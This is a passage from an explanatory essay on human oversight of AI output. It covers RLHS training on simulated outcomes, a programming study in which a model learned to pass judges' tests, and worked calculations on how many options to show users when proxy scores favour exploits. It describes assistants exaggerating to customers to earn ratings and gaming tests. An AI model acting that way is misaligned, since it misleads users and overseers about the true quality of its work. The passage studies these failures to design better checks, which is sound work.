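Independent checks have better support. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate what happened after each purchase, and simulated customers gave ratings only after seeing the outcome. Training on these later ratings raised both satisfaction and true value. An online study with human participants also found better results and higher satisfaction. The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so exaggeration no longer earns a higher rating.

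Testers should likewise check a menu using evidence that the generator can't influence. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the judges' own tests didn't meet this standard because they resembled the tests the model had learned to pass.

### How much attention a menu is worth

Every option takes time to check, so people with a fixed amount of time judge each one less accurately when there are more of them. Suppose someone divides half an hour equally among the options, and the variance of their judging error is 1 at six minutes per option and doubles when the time halves. Without exploits, a menu of five options is worth 0.82, a menu of ten is worth 0.89, and a menu of twenty is worth 0.84. If each option has a 2% chance of containing an unspotted exploit, the best menu has three options and is worth 0.34.

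A coding agent may make hundreds of choices in a day, and a user who has to approve all of them will soon stop reading, even if each menu has only three options. It makes more sense to reserve menus for choices that are hard to reverse or that depend on the user's taste. Airline pilots shown a suggested route tended to treat it as the default, so a tired user would probably do the same with the first option listed.

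A single answer is no safer, despite the problems with human choice. Suppose a system generates 100 candidates, each with a 2% chance of being an exploit, and the proxy always ranks exploits first. If the system shows only the top-scoring candidate, the user has an 87% chance of getting an exploit, and the expected value is −4.1. If it instead draws five candidates at random and lets the user choose, the expected value is 0.26, even if the user never recognises an exploit. Most of this improvement comes from not selecting the highest score, since one candidate drawn at random has an expected value of −0.10. The user's choice adds the remaining 0.36.

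The choice is worth much more when people can judge outcomes directly. If the user recognised every exploit and judged the other options exactly, five options would be worth 1.15 and ten would be worth 1.53, so a larger menu would help again. Someone choosing between five versions of a web page can come close to this by opening each page and trying its buttons. Someone choosing between five pension plans can't test them this way, because the results will take decades to appear. They would probably do better to spend the time having an independent adviser examine two or three of the plans.
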